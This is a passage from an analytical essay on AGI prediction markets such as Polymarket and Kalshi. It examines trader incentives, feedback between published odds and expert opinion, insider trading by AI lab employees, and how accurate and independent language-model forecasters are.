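But the reasons Gómez-Cram and colleagues give for the analysts' weakness, infrequent updates and conflicts of interest, do apply to AI. The Institute's panel gave its AGI dates in the spring of 2026, four months before GPT-6 Astra, while a trader could respond to Astra within minutes. Laboratory leaders raise money on the promise of AGI, and some critics have built their reputations on doubting it. Neither group loses much by making a wrong forecast, while a trader who lets loyalty affect her estimate can expect to lose money.

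Markets are also open to people without credentials. An electrician who knows how long a data centre takes to connect to the grid would never get onto an expert panel, but she can buy No. This is probably the best argument that a market could have information that experts don't. It is weaker for AGI contracts, because the average trade in Polymarket's AGI contracts was about $23 and an expert who spotted an error could earn little by correcting it.

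Prices may depend on only a few traders anyway. The Jerusalem Post reports on a separate study by Gómez-Cram and the same colleagues, which covered $13.76 billion of trading by 1.72 million Polymarket accounts. About 3 per cent of traders accounted for most price discovery, the movement of prices towards the eventual outcome. Three per cent of the 504 traders in Polymarket's OpenAI contract would be 15 people. If those 15 were machine-learning engineers in San Francisco, the price would mostly reflect the opinions of a small group of experts.

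### What traders and experts share

Traders and experts follow much the same news. METR's measurements were the main input to the original AI Futures model, the Institute's panel forecasts them, and anyone trading AGI contracts can read them. If success on METR's software tasks is a poor guide to messier work, the modelers, the panel and the traders could all be too early for the same reason.

Prices follow releases and benchmark results. The Deep View, a newsletter, reports that the odds of xAI's Grok being the best AI model at the end of 2025 rose to 35 per cent for two weeks in March, around the time Grok-3 beat its rivals on several benchmarks, and then fell back. However, traders also favoured Google's Gemini long before Gemini 3 came out, so they weren't only reacting to the latest scores. They may have judged Google's prospects well, or some of them may have known what Google was building.

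Many traders may also own shares in AI companies, though no count is available. Someone who bought Nvidia shares because she expects AGI soon has the same reason to buy Yes. An investor worried about her Nvidia shares might buy No as insurance. Either way, the price would reflect hopes and fears that already affect the stock market.

Published odds also influence the people whose opinions they are supposed to check. *Price as Focal Point* argues that a price turns scattered private views into a public reference point, and that this affects donors, journalists and other influential people more than ordinary voters. After Joe Biden's debate in June 2024, Polymarket's odds that he would withdraw rose from about 19 to 50 per cent by the next day. Donors and party officials were then reacting to the odds as well as to the debate.

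Suppose experts put the chance of some AI milestone at 10 per cent and traders put it at 30 per cent. If each group reads the other's forecast and moves halfway towards it, both will say 20 per cent, but their forecasts will no longer be independent. A journalist who sees them agree might have more confidence in 20 per cent, although nobody has learned anything about AI. The original disagreement was more informative because it showed how uncertain the question was.

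*Price as Focal Point* calls the strength of this feedback an open empirical question, since donors respond to polls, news and odds all at once. It also predicts that lasting price changes will have more influence than spikes. If so, the jump in Polymarket's AGI price after Jensen Huang's March remark should have had little effect, since the jump had reversed by mid-May.

The same work notes that Polymarket's 2024 election market had the most influence in the summer, when trading was thin and small trades moved the price a lot. The price became harder to move only near the vote. If AGI markets follow this pattern, journalists will quote them most while small trades can still move their prices a lot.

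AGI markets can also affect the events they forecast, because the companies can read the odds on their own announcements. A high price might make an announcement seem less outlandish, or convince executives that it would no longer impress anyone. Channel NewsAsia reported that prediction-market bets were influencing how retail investors speculated on big stock-market listings such as Anthropic's.

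Prices on different exchanges aren't independent of each other. During the 2024 election, Polymarket's prices predicted later prices on Kalshi, but not the other way around.

### Insiders

AI lab employees who trade on what they know make a price more accurate but less independent. If an OpenAI engineer buys Yes because she has seen the launch plan, the price moves towards the right answer, but it now partly reflects OpenAI's own information. A reporter who hears the launch date from a source at OpenAI and then checks it against Polymarket may be relying on the same team for both.

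Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which reproduces a WIRED report, says OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. OpenAI did not name the employee or specify the trades. The data firm Unusual Whales separately flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspicious, going back to March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser, 13 brand-new accounts bet $309,486 on the right outcome. Another new account bet in November 2023 that Sam Altman would return as chief executive, made over $16,000 and never traded again.

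None of that proves who owned the accounts. New accounts that win are suspicious, but an analyst who searches thousands of markets will also find some accounts that were just lucky. *ForesightFlow* (2026), which proposes a way to detect such trading, also lists several OpenAI launches among its suspected cases.

The best-documented case involves Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer. In May 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced fraud and money-laundering charges against him in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*. Prosecutors allege that he used confidential Google data to risk about $2.75 million on Polymarket and made about $1.2 million. The charges centre on Google's list of the year's top searches, not on AI, but Dubach reports in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* that the same account had earlier made over $150,000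 by predicting when Google would launch Gemini 3.0.

Google told Broadband Breakfast that an employee accused of insider trading on Polymarket had used a tool available to all staff, but that betting on confidential information seriously breached its policies (*Google Employee Accused of Insider Trading on Polymarket*, 2026). OpenAI also forbids staff to use confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets. The Information reported in December 2025 that more companies were extending their share-trading rules to cover prediction markets. National Law Review's *New Bets, New Risks* lists product-release dates among the information that could expose employees to prosecution.

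The exchanges have been less consistent about insider trading. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, once praised the "financial incentive to divulge information to the market", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Kalshi says it bans insider trading, and Quartz reports that it has run more than 200 investigations. The rules for Kalshi's any-company AGI contract, as Solflare reproduces them, bar anyone with material non-public information, as well as employees of the organisations Kalshi uses to verify the outcome. Those organisations include news outlets and the company itself, so on a plain reading the rules bar all staff of a company that announces AGI.

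If everyone obeyed these rules, Kalshi's price would be more independent of the laboratories but would lack the best short-term information. Coplan has a reasonable point about accuracy, but insiders can wait so long to trade that readers get little benefit. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) describes suspected insiders who bet on an American strike on Iran. One account placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market still implied a 17 per cent chance of a strike.

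No insider knows an AGI date years ahead, so inside knowledge matters much more for short contracts than for long ones. In April 2026, Kalshi's prices implied a 15 per cent chance that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027 and a 44 per cent chance that it would do so before 2030. If the chance of an announcement were otherwise constant over the life of each contract, an employee who knew that OpenAI would not announce AGI for six months would lower her estimate to about 5 per cent for the short contract but only to about 40 per cent for the long one.

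Insiders may have better judgement about the remaining years, because they see experiments that outsiders don't. But this is still expert judgement, and people who work on AGI may share the same optimism. Their trading would make the price of a 2030 contract more like a survey of laboratory staff.

### Automated forecasters

Language models now forecast too, and some trade. They could provide a cheap second opinion if they were accurate and made different mistakes from people.

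AI models are fairly accurate forecasters. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives results from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of models on real events. As of October 2025, models had overtaken the median member of the public, but GPT-4.5's Brier score of 0.101 was still somewhat worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. More recent models may have narrowed that gap.

In a spring 2026 Metaculus tournament, the best of the site's own bots in that account ranked 33rd against 1,130 people. That rank overstates its skill, because many people answered only a few questions. Against the 54 who forecast on most of the questions, it also ranked 33rd, which is below the middle. In an earlier test, in the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus compared bots with ten professional forecasters on 93 questions, and every professional beat every bot.

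A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objects that ForecastBench compares a single model with a crowd's median forecast, which benefits from averaging. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that people and AI get the best results together.

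Even if the bots are accurate, they are weak evidence that prices are independent of expert opinion. Metaculus's own bots search the news, run the same short prompt five times and combine the answers. The articles they read quote experts and market odds, and their models were trained on much the same text. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying, but an AGI price on Polymarket is public, so bots can copy it.

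Adding more bots doesn't solve this. If *n* equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation *ρ*, averaging them multiplies the typical error by

√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / *n*).

Metaculus ran 42 bots in that 2025 tournament. If their errors were uncorrelated, averaging their forecasts would cut the typical error by about 85 per cent. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, an invented but plausible figure for models that read the same news, averaging would cut it by only about 10 per cent. If many of the traders in an AGI market consulted such models, the price could reflect hundreds of people's trades but little more independent judgement than a single model's forecast.
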